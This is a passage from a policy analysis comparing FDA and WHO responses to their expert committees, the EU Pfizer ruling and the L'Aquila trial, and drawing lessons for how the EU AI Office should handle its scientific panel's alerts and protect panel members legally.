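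When the FDA agreed with a committee, the committee may have persuaded it, or both may have reached the same conclusion separately from the same trial results. Officials may also have picked members or written questions in a way that made the answer they wanted likely. Daval and colleagues mention these possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them. To help do so, researchers could compare the FDA reviewers' opinions, which usually appear in the briefing documents before a meeting, with the agency's final decisions. Cases where the FDA changed its position after a vote would be better evidence of influence than cases where everyone agreed from the start.

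### Is the FDA stricter than its advisers?

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

Daval and colleagues concluded that the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, which seems to be the opposite result. But they measured agreement on new drugs twice, and the two results support different conclusions.

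| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable votes that the FDA followed** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| **Unfavourable votes that the FDA followed** | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| **Cases where the FDA was stricter** | 22 | 5 |
| **Cases where the FDA was more lenient** | 8 | 20 |
| **Overall agreement** | 86% | 88% |

(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

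After one year, the FDA was stricter than its panels in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), very close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 20 of 25, because it had kept approving drugs, both those the panels had voted for and those they had voted against. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

A decision that looks stricter than the committee's advice may therefore only be slower. The FDA may agree with a committee that a drug works but delay approval until the company fixes a problem at its factory, which the committee never considered. An approval two years after an unfavourable vote may rest on a trial that had not finished when the committee met. The FDA could have asked its advisers about the new evidence, but it held second votes on only eight drugs in 12 years. The committee changed its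 vote from no to yes on six of these, and the FDA later approved all eight.

The length of follow-up does not explain the whole gap, because Daval and colleagues' one-year disagreement rate for new drugs was 14%, still well below 22%. Zhang and colleagues covered other medical products as well as drugs, and found more disagreement over safety measures than over approvals. The studies also counted votes differently. If a committee voted on several questions, Daval and colleagues treated a single favourable answer as a favourable recommendation. They also left out ties, which *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts as disagreements.

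Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice of a divided committee. EU officials might similarly find it easier to close an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 than one that passed by 50 to 10.

The FDA committee votes most like qualified alerts are those on whether to act against a drug already on sale, for example by adding a warning or withdrawing it. The FDA followed 23 of the 26 safety recommendations that Daval and colleagues could compare with its actions. In the other three cases, it did less than the committee wanted. For instance, one committee voted to end over-the-counter sales of epinephrine for use in nebulisers, but the FDA did not end them. Three cases are too few to establish a tendency, but the FDA's strictness about new products may not extend to products people already use.

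### Aducanumab

The best-known recent disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen later sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, the company said that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly than those on a placebo, although the other trial showed no benefit.

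On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its neurology committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. In an unusual arrangement, the FDA had prepared the main briefing document jointly with Biogen, and it was mostly favourable to the drug. Officials who frame the evidence for a committee evidently cannot always get the answer they want.

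The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, using accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the reduction in amyloid. Officials had told the committee in November that they were not using amyloid in this way, so members had never voted on whether the reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

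Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval probably the worst in recent US history. He also co-authored Daval and colleagues' study, so his views may have shaped its criticism of how the FDA uses committees, but its vote counts come from public records.

The drug had little success after its approval. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Congressional investigators reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been full of irregularities. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab to concentrate on other treatments, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

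The FDA was legally free to overrule its committee, and it published its reasons. Its mistake was to change the question after the vote without consulting the experts again. The AI Office could make a similar mistake if it closed an alert about a model's hacking abilities because the provider had added a new safeguard. That might be a good reason, but the panel should have a chance to test the safeguard first.

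### Asking less often

A regulator can also avoid disagreeing with its panel by not asking for advice. The FDA's drug committees held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. They also cite an earlier study that found committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 and 6% of those approved in 2021.

The rate of agreement stayed fairly steady while the number of meetings fell, so the agreement rate alone would not show the decline. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets Daval and colleagues' results as a sign that the FDA avoids reconvening its advisers before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That is possible, but the results do not show officials' motives. The FDA may also have held fewer meetings because they are expensive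 to prepare and because the pandemic disrupted its work.

Covid-19 boosters are a clearer example. In September 2021, the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for the general population. Two months later, the FDA authorised the extra dose for all adults without consulting the committee again.

In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. He argued that they had become less necessary because the agency was publishing its rejection letters to companies. But publishing a decision is no substitute for a committee that can disagree with officials before they make it. Tidmarsh left the agency that November.

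The FDA still holds such votes. In 2026, its committee on cell and gene therapies met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit a wider range of committee members. More recruits will not make the committees more influential unless officials also bring them difficult questions.

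Regulators can also be wrong to follow a panel. In July, FDA advisers narrowly supported wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or beneficial. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the votes as a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. If the FDA follows this advice, its agreement rate will rise, but patients may not be better off.

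### Every WHO emergency decision

WHO Emergency Committees have considered 12 events. The table lists their advice on whether to declare an emergency, but not their later advice on whether to keep one in force.

| Event | Committee's advice | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, April 2009 | Declare | Declared |
| MERS coronavirus, 2013–2015 | Do not declare, over a series of meetings | Not declared |
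| Polio, 2014 | Declare | Declared |
| Ebola in West Africa, August 2014 | Declare | Declared |
| Zika and linked birth defects, February 2016 | Declare | Declared |
| Yellow fever in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), 2016 | Do not declare, at two meetings | Not declared |
| Ebola in north-western DRC, May 2018 | Do not declare | Not declared |
| Ebola in eastern DRC, 2018–2019 | Do not declare, at three meetings; then declare in July 2019 | Not declared; then declared |
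| Covid-19, January 2020 | Divided on 22–23 January; declare on 30 January | Not declared; then declared |
| Mpox, 2022 | Do not declare in June; no consensus in July | Not declared; then declared |
| Mpox, August 2024 | Declare | Declared |
| Ebola in the DRC and Uganda, May 2026 | Agreed two days after the declaration | Declared before the committee met |

Whenever a committee gave clear advice before the decision, the Director-General followed it. In two unusual cases the committee was divided, and in a third it had not yet met. Jee (2020), who sat on the Covid-19 committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that the WHO based its Covid-19 declaration on the committee's recommendations.

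The WHO's Director-General seems to defer to the emergency committee more than the FDA defers to its panels, but there are far fewer cases, and the Director-General chooses the committee's members and decides when to convene them. The WHO does not declare an emergency for every deadly international outbreak. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2026 Ebola outbreak with a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship the same month, which the WHO did not declare an emergency. The paper attributes the difference to how each disease spreads, its potential to cause an epidemic, its effect on travel and trade, and geopolitics, on which a committee of disease specialists has no special authority.

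### The mpox decision of 2022

When the WHO's mpox committee first met in June 2022, it advised by consensus that the outbreak was not an international emergency, although some members had doubts. Countries had reported 3,040 cases by then. The WHO accepted the advice, though many outside experts criticised it, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*.

Four weeks later, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. Director-General Tedros called the committee back on 21 July, and it met for seven hours without reaching a consensus. Members who opposed a declaration pointed out that few patients were dying and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, who might face more stigma if the WHO declared an emergency. Supporters expected the outbreak to keep growing and thought a declaration would help contain it.

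Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, although his committee had split nine to six against it. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* reports that he called the split "very close" for a group that normally decides by consensus. His main reason for the declaration was that monkeypox had spread quickly to new countries in ways that scientists did not understand well. Inquirer News' *Monkeypox outbreak is global health emergency* notes that he had typically endorsed his committees' recommendations.

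Tedros also overruled the experts in a good way, by explaining his reasons in public (transcript in WHO 2022) so that readers could compare them with the committee's published arguments. New cases peaked in August, and he ended the emergency in May 2023 on the committee's advice. It is hard to say how much the declaration helped, because vaccination and changes in behaviour also slowed the virus.

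### Declaring first and asking afterwards

Tedros went further on 17 May 2026, when he declared an emergency over Ebola in the DRC and Uganda without waiting for a committee. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases by then, but the Congolese province of Ituri had 246 suspected cases. Two infected travellers had reached Kampala, Uganda's capital, and no approved vaccine existed for the species of the virus involved, Bundibugyo. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) said the evidence pointed to a much larger outbreak than officials had detected.

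Tedros said this was the first time a Director-General had done this, in remarks published by WHO (2026). He relied on Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, which requires the Director-General to consult the affected countries about a possible emergency and, if they agree that there is one, to seek the committee's views on temporary recommendations to governments. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency.

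That agreement is weaker evidence than a vote before the declaration would have been, because members who disagreed would have had to publicly contradict the Director-General two days after he made the declaration. They may well have been convinced anyway, since the number of suspected cases had more than doubled by the day after they met.

Later events supported the decision to act quickly. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and the next day the Director-General accepted the committee's advice to continue the emergency. The early declaration did not stop the outbreak, but in 2019 the committee was still advising against a declaration after more than 2,000 cases.

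The European Commission can also act before its panel does, as it did when it sent its first requests for information in August. So the AI Office does not have to wait for an alert if it is more worried than the panel.

### The Pfizer rule

EU courts have set requirements for institutions that reject expert advice. In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined new Danish evidence and concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health.

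Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, held that the institutions did not have to follow the committee's opinion. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give reasons at least as scientifically sound as the opinion. It can rely on other evidence of equal weight or on parts of the committee's own analysis.

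The court upheld the ban. It accepted that the institutions could act before scientists had proved the danger, provided the risk was more than hypothetical. It also said that experts should not have the final word, because they have scientific authority but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility.

### Does the rule cover a closed alert?

Suppose the panel sends an alert that a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, and the AI Office closes the alert because officials think the model's safeguards are good enough. This would reject a scientific judgement, so the reasoning in *Pfizer* suggests that the office should have tests or expert analysis as strong as the panel's.

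But officials could instead accept that the panel's suspicion is reasonable and decide that other models are more urgent. That decision would not contradict the panel, and an office so short of staff will often be able to give this reason truthfully.

It would also be difficult to get the question before a court. Pfizer could sue because the Council had banned its product. Closing an alert does not change the provider's legal position, and the provider would have no reason to object. The AI Act gives panel members no right to challenge the closure. A national government or the European Parliament could more easily show that it was entitled to sue, but it would still need an act with legal effects to challenge. If the AI Office missed its two-week deadline, either could bring a case for failure to act, although the office could end the dispute by closing the alert.

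A company that builds products on the model might have a slightly better chance. The AI Act lets such companies complain to the AI Office when they think a provider has broken the rules. If a company complained about the same danger and the office dismissed both the complaint and the alert, the company could argue that the office owed it proper reasons. No court has decided such a case under the Act.

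The *Pfizer* rule is more likely to help providers. If the panel advised that a model did not pose systemic risk and the Commission designated it anyway, the provider could go to court and demand reasons of equal scientific weight. The rule therefore exposes the Commission to more legal risk when it is stricter than its experts than when it is more lenient. In *Pfizer* itself, however, the institution was stricter than its experts and won.

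The European Ombudsman could partly correct this imbalance. People can complain without showing a personal interest, and in an inquiry the Ombudsman could use *Pfizer* as a standard for judging the regulator's reasons. But someone would first have to know that the alert existed.

### Should alerts be binding?

At present, the AI Office only has to evaluate alerts and make a decision. If alerts were presumptively binding, the Commission would have to act unless it could give good reasons not to. If they were fully binding, it would have to take a particular step, such as designating the model.

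There is a serious case for giving alerts more force. A majority of the experts the Commission chose has already backed each alert, but officials have more to lose by acting on it than by closing it. The provider may sue if they take a measure, while probably nobody outside the office will notice if they do nothing.

Defenders of the Commission's discretion can quote the court's point about political responsibility. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but voters have no comparable way to remove a panel for a bad decision. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has also limited how far EU institutions can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. A panel that could designate models by majority vote could be challenged on this ground.

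Binding alerts might also lead the panel to send fewer warnings. In the earlier example, a missed danger was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 5%. If a binding alert immediately imposed extra duties on the provider and made each false alarm four times as bad, the threshold would rise to 4/23, or about 17%. A typical flagged model in that example had a 14% chance of being dangerous, so the panel should send an alert under the present rules but not if alerts were binding.

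This objection depends on what the alert triggers. A request for information takes some of a company's staff time, so a false alarm that led only to a request would add little burden. The panel would also have little room for political judgement, since the Commission would still decide what to do with the answers.

The EU already has a model that falls between optional advice and binding orders. The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the financial system, can send recommendations to governments, regulators and the Commission. Recipients must report what they have done in response or justify doing nothing. Most of the board's voting members are central bank governors, whose advice is harder to ignore than that of professors, but the procedure does not depend on their status.

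Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation could require the AI Office to respond to an alert by requesting information from the provider, unless it gives the panel and the AI Board written reasons for not doing so within the same two weeks. Acceptable reasons would include already having the information or having found a mistake in the panel's tests. The office could cite a lack of staff only if it said when it would return to the alert. With the half-dozen alerts a year in the earlier example, this would be a modest burden for an office that has sent requests to dozens of companies since August.

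Officials might respond with standard phrases, but the Board's members could at least see if the same phrase kept appearing and ask about it.

### What to expect from the AI Office

Judging by health agencies, regulators seldom reject a formal warning outright. The FDA followed 88% of its committees' safety recommendations, and no WHO Director-General has refused to declare an emergency when a committee advised one. If the AI Office behaved similarly, it would take some action after most alerts.

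There is good reason to doubt that the FDA and WHO records show how the EU's AI Office will respond to its scientific panel. The FDA and the WHO ask for advice when they already think there may be a problem, and they choose the moment. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert without being asked, on a subject the office has not planned for and when its staff are busy. The FDA and WHO records contain very few cases of unwelcome advice of this kind.

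Delay is also easier for the AI Office than for the FDA. If the FDA does not act on an application for a new drug, the drug stays off the market, and the company and patients complain. A model stays on sale unless the AI Office acts on an alert, so the provider has nothing to complain about when the office delays.

No one should expect the office to confirm most of the panel's suspicions. In the earlier example, about six alerts in seven were false, so an office that designated or restricted every model in an alert would be far too trusting. A better measure of deference is whether the office investigated each suspicion properly or explained why it did not. How long it took to reach a conclusion also matters.

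The office's first few responses will be weak evidence of how often it acts on alerts. Even if it takes a measure after each of its first five alerts, its long-run rate could be as low as 55%, because an office that acts on 55% of alerts has about a one in 20 chance of acting on five in a row. The panel should start keeping its own record now, with the date of each alert, the vote, the office's response and any reasons it gave. Members' successors will need this record, even though it may have only a dozen entries by the time the members' terms end in 2028.

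## Legal risks for scientists who give official advice

Members of the EU panel face personal risks that the AI Office does not. A provider could sue them over an alert, and people harmed by a model could blame them for staying silent. The best-known prosecution of scientists over official advice followed an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009.

### The meeting before the earthquake

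Small earthquakes had shaken the area since late 2008, with more than 100 in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas, a method most scientists did not accept. On 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Department of Civil Protection, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes a phone call in which he told a regional politician that the meeting was "more of a media move" and that he wanted to calm people.

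Members of the Major Risks Commission, which advised the department, met with other specialists for an hour. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who nominally chaired the meeting, also warned that a large earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning.

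Local and national media broadcast a more comforting interview instead of the information from the press conference after the meeting. In the interview, recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy technical head, told a local television station that the tremors were normal and there was no danger. He said it was a good sign that they were releasing energy, and recommended a glass of wine.

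Two more tremors shook the city late on 5 April and soon after midnight. Many families traditionally went outdoors after a strong tremor, but this time some stayed inside. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake came at 3:32 a.m.

### A trial about reassurance

Prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists of contributing to 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. The trial court's written reasons, the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), give the charge as negligent cooperation in manslaughter and injury.

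Prosecutors alleged that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and falsely reassured the public. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, which examines almost 1,000 pages of the court's reasons, corrects many scientists' belief that the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The trial judge, Marco Billi, agreed that no one could have predicted it (*Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial*, Physics Today, 2013), but he held that the experts should have considered how many people lived in weak buildings. On 22 October 2012, he sentenced all seven to six years in prison.

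The misunderstanding is partly excusable, because Billi held that the risk of an earthquake was foreseeable even though the earthquake was not. Legal scholars objected to this distinction, asking how the experts could have foreseen the damage without knowing whether an earthquake would happen or how strong it would be (Crispi 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*). Billi also did not appoint independent experts to establish what seismologists could reasonably have said at the time.

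### How a statement can cause a death

To convict anyone, the courts had to link words spoken on 31 March to buildings that collapsed six days later. Italian lawyers call this kind of link "psychic causation", which Crispi describes as a chain of three events: a statement, a decision that a listener makes because of it, and physical harm that results from the decision.

Billi relied on an anthropologist's theory about how official information shapes people's behaviour and treated it as a scientific law. The appeal court rejected the theory because it lacked proper scientific validation. The judges relied instead on common experience, reasoning that people usually trust public authorities that appear to have science behind them. They then examined testimony about each victim to determine whether that person normally went outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis's reassurance and had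 stayed indoors because of it.

Using this approach, the appeal court cleared De Bernardinis in November 2014 over 16 deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The court cut his sentence to two years.

The link was also hard to prove in a civil case over the deaths of seven students. An appeal court rejected their families' claim for compensation from the Italian government (L'Indipendente, *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti*, 2024). The judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students, and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*).

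### Why only the official remained guilty

The appeal court acquitted all six scientists. Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction on 20 November 2015. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from Italy's seismology institute (INGV), says the courts found that the six had committed no crime.

Billi had treated the seven as a group, but the appeal judges considered what each person had said. They found no evidence that a different assessment of the tremors was scientifically possible. They also decided that the scientists were advising the department, which was responsible for informing the public. One scientist gave television interviews after the meeting, but he said only that nobody could predict earthquakes. No witness mentioned his interviews as a reason for staying indoors.

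De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had given scientific opinions on television without waiting to hear from the experts. His claim about the release of energy was wrong, and he did not correct it at the press conference.

Crispi doubts that even this conviction was sound. The appeal court showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured, but gave much less attention to whether he could have foreseen their deaths. The judges reasoned that nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen one.

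Imperiale and Vanclay are less sympathetic to the scientists, calling the meeting a political stunt and arguing that the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian rules did not define a proper risk assessment. According to the trial evidence, two of the scientists phoned Bertolaso that evening to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". AGI (2016) reported that although Bertolaso had inspired the meeting, a judge acquitted him in a separate trial in 2016.

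The L'Aquila case offers little reason to fear sending an alert, because the danger there came from reassurance. EU panel members should be more careful when they decide against an alert. If an official then announced that 60 experts had found a model safe, people might rely on a conclusion the panel never reached. The chair should publicly correct such a statement, even if the law does not require it.

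### What an EU panel member could face

| Reason for the case | Who could bring it | Where | What might protect the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken alert | The provider | EU courts against the Union; possibly a national court against the member | The high standard for Union liability; possibly immunity |
| Defamation | The provider or its executives | National court | Truth, honest opinion and the EU rules against abusive lawsuits |
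| Disclosure of secrets | The provider, or a prosecutor if national law makes it a crime | National court | Narrow exceptions for disclosures in the public interest |
| An alert never sent | People harmed by the model, or a prosecutor | National court; EU courts for claims against the Union | No clear duty to send an alert, and causation that is hard to prove |

A provider that lost money because of a mistaken alert would probably sue the Union, which can pay far more than an individual scientist. Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Union must compensate people for damage that its institutions or servants unlawfully cause while performing their duties. The provider would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage and a direct causal link. An honest mistake would rarely be enough, especially as an alert only has to express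 a reasoned suspicion.

The Court of Justice applied this standard in 2000 when it rejected a damages claim against the Commission by Bergaderm, a French company that had gone into liquidation after the Commission restricted an ingredient in its sun oil. The Commission had consulted a scientific committee about the ingredient's cancer risk.

The Union would probably be responsible for the panel's alerts even when members are unpaid, because sending alerts is an official task under the AI Act. Article 340 does not make liability depend on a salary or full-time work. But no court has applied Article 340 to the panel, and the article does not clearly prevent a company from also suing a member in a national court.

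### Defamation and abusive lawsuits

A company could sue a panel member for defamation where the member lives and sometimes where the statement caused harm. A claim over an alert that only officials have read would be weak. A member's interviews and social media posts are riskier because more people see them and they may fall outside the member's official work.

A company can make criticism expensive without winning in court. In 2007, the American company NMT Medical sued the British cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst in London over his comments about research on its heart device. He had to defend himself for more than three years, until the company went into liquidation in 2011.

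The EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits in 2024, and member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, penalise companies that bring abusive ones, and require them to provide security for the costs of the case. The directive covers civil cases with a cross-border element, so it should apply if an American AI company sues a panel member in Spain. It also protects people in the EU against enforcement of judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the Union.

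The directive does not cover criminal cases, however. It protects people who exercise rights such as freedom of expression on matters of public interest, and a company might argue that someone who drafts a confidential alert is instead carrying out an official function. This argument seems weak because the directive also mentions scientific freedom, but a court might take months to reject it.

### Leaks

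Article 339 of the same treaty expressly applies to "members of committees", so even unpaid panel members are bound by professional secrecy. Because the article sets no punishment, a prosecutor would need a national criminal law that covers the disclosure, and such laws differ between countries.

If a panel member leaked a company's trade secrets, the company could ask a national court for damages and an order to stop further disclosure. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has an exception for people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest. But a dangerous capability is not necessarily misconduct, so a member who relied on this exception would be taking a serious risk.

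It should be safe to include the same secrets in an alert, because the European Commission's Implementing Regulation provides a secure interface for alerts and their supporting evidence. The member should still include only what the AI Office needs.

### The alert that nobody sent

If a model helped someone carry out an attack, the victims might discover that panel members had worried about the model months earlier. The victims would have difficulty suing those members, because Article 90 allows but does not require the panel to send alerts.

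Causation would be even harder to prove than in L'Aquila. The victims would have to show that at least 31 members would have voted for the alert, that the AI Office would have acted on it, and that the provider would have fixed the problem before the attack. They might have a stronger case against a member who had publicly promised that the model was safe.

### Do EU immunities cover the panel?

Article 11 of the EU's treaty protocol on privileges and immunities (European Union, 2012) protects the EU's "officials and other servants" from legal proceedings over their official acts, including what they say or write in that role. The protection continues after they leave.

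The European Parliament and the Council decide which categories of staff Article 11 covers. Their regulation mainly lists people employed under the EU's staff rules, so panel members probably do not qualify. Paying a member to act as rapporteur would not make them an EU employee.

Article 10 of the protocol is more promising because it gives "customary privileges, immunities and facilities" to members of the Union's advisory bodies while they perform their duties and travel to and from meetings. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* calls the panel "an expert advisory body", which supports counting it among those bodies.

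But the treaty uses the term "advisory bodies" for the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. A company's lawyers would argue that Article 10 covers only members of those two committees. They could add that the protocol does not explain which immunities are "customary", whereas Article 11 clearly describes protection from lawsuits. Panel members would be unwise to rely on Article 10 until a court decides whether it protects them.

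These immunities may also offer little protection outside the EU. Article 11 applies "in the territory of each Member State", so even if it covered the panel, it would not protect a panelist sued in Britain or the United States.

The Implementing Regulation has no clause on members' liability, immunity or legal costs. Members are appointed "in their personal capacity", so a university's insurance might not cover their panel work. The Commission cannot extend Article 11 to them on its own, but it could promise in their appointment terms to pay for their legal defence and any damages arising from good-faith work. Members should ask for this in writing before they draft an alert.

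### Protection at the FDA and the WHO

FDA advisers have much clearer protection. They usually serve as special government employees, a category for part-time or temporary government workers. If someone sues an adviser for negligence in official work, the Justice Department can certify that the adviser was acting within the scope of the job, and the United States then replaces the adviser as the defendant. The law covers people who serve "with or without compensation".

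When the government replaces an adviser as the defendant, the person suing can be left with no remedy. The US government has not agreed to pay damages for defamation by its employees, for example, so a court would normally dismiss such a case. The adviser's protection does not cover crimes, and an adviser who leaks trade secrets can go to prison.

WHO experts rely on a 1947 convention on the immunities of the UN's specialised agencies. In countries that apply it to the WHO, members of WHO committees are immune from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in their official functions, even after their work ends. The WHO must waive an expert's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the WHO's interests.

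A similar immunity protected Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who served as an unpaid UN expert on judicial independence. After he commented on Malaysian court cases in a 1995 magazine interview, companies and others sued him for defamation, seeking more than $100 million in total. Malaysian courts at first allowed the claims to proceed. In 1999, the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune and should not have to bear the costs the Malaysian courts had imposed, but an EU panel member could not be sure of the same result.

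### Threats against scientists

Panel members could also face pressure outside the courts. In 2021, the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, reaching most of them through organisations that put scientists in touch with journalists. Of the 321 who responded, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats. Those who reported the most frequent attacks were the most likely to say the experience had affected their willingness to give interviews.

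The respondents chose to take part, and scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer. A survey by the journal Science had a similar weakness. The journal contacted 9,585 researchers who had published on Covid-19 and received only 510 replies. Of those who replied, 38% reported at least one kind of attack, ranging from insults to death threats. These surveys show that threats were a real problem, but not what share of all scientists received them.

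In May 2021, a Belgian soldier who had threatened the virologist Marc Van Ranst disappeared with stolen weapons. The police moved Van Ranst and his family to a safe house, where they stayed for several weeks until passers-by found the soldier's body in the woods.

Most panel members are less famous than Van Ranst, and an anonymous vote count would help keep attention away from individuals. The Commission could also give members a contact for reporting threats and help them remove their home addresses from the internet. Universities often lack experience in dealing with threats, particularly those from another country.

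### Visa bans

In December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans' views. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act, and the other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of those four, Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

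None of the five sits on the EU's scientific panel, and no panel member is publicly known to have faced a similar measure. But the panel advises on rules that apply to American companies, and the US government opposes international AI regulation. A visa ban would be a serious loss for an AI researcher who needs to attend American conferences or work with American laboratories.

Immunity from lawsuits would not stop the United States from refusing a panel member a visa, because governments have wide discretion over which foreigners they admit. The United States has also imposed financial sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an unpaid UN expert on the Palestinian territories, although UN experts have legal immunity for their official work. The Commission could protest on a panel member's behalf and pay for travel to meetings elsewhere, but it could not make the United States grant a visa.

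### Does legal fear change advice?

After the L'Aquila verdict in October 2012, the president of the Major Risks Commission, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned along with other senior members. Maiani said the commission could no longer work calmly. In January 2013, six days after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake in Tuscany, officials there warned of possible further tremors in the area, and thousands of people spent the night outdoors. No large earthquake followed that night. Some observers blamed the verdict for the officials' caution, but the recent earthquake may have led them to send the same warning anyway.

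Medicine offers better evidence. At the time, active-duty members of the US military could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there could. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to study doctors' immunity from lawsuits and found that it reduced the intensity of inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to do more than their patients needed.

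Members of the EU panel who fear being sued by an AI provider might vote against alerts, while those who fear blame after an accident might vote for too many. Voting against alerts seems more likely, because a company would know which alert had harmed it and could afford to sue, whereas accident victims would first have to discover that the panel had considered an alert and decided against it.

The Commission filled all 60 places despite the legal uncertainty. But applicants may not have thought about the uncertainty, and nobody knows how many suitable people did not apply. If a company sued a member over the first alert, recruiting for the next term could become much harder.

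### How much immunity is enough?

Complete immunity would go too far because it would protect a panel member who took a bribe from a provider's competitor or knowingly invented a test result. It could also deprive injured people of compensation, as the US rules on defamation do.

Carelessness is a harder case. A member who misreads a test could unintentionally harm a company, but few people would want to draft an alert on uncertain evidence if judges could order them to pay damages. The panel can correct or withdraw the alert, and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. These seem better responses to a careless mistake than a personal lawsuit.

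The EU should therefore give panel members immunity for their official work, but not for bribery, deliberate falsehoods or unlawful disclosure of secrets. Companies and members of the public could still seek compensation from the EU under Article 340. The Commission should be able to waive a member's immunity, as it can for its own officials, but the AI Office should not make that decision alone. Its staff might be too willing to waive immunity for a member whose alert had embarrassed them.
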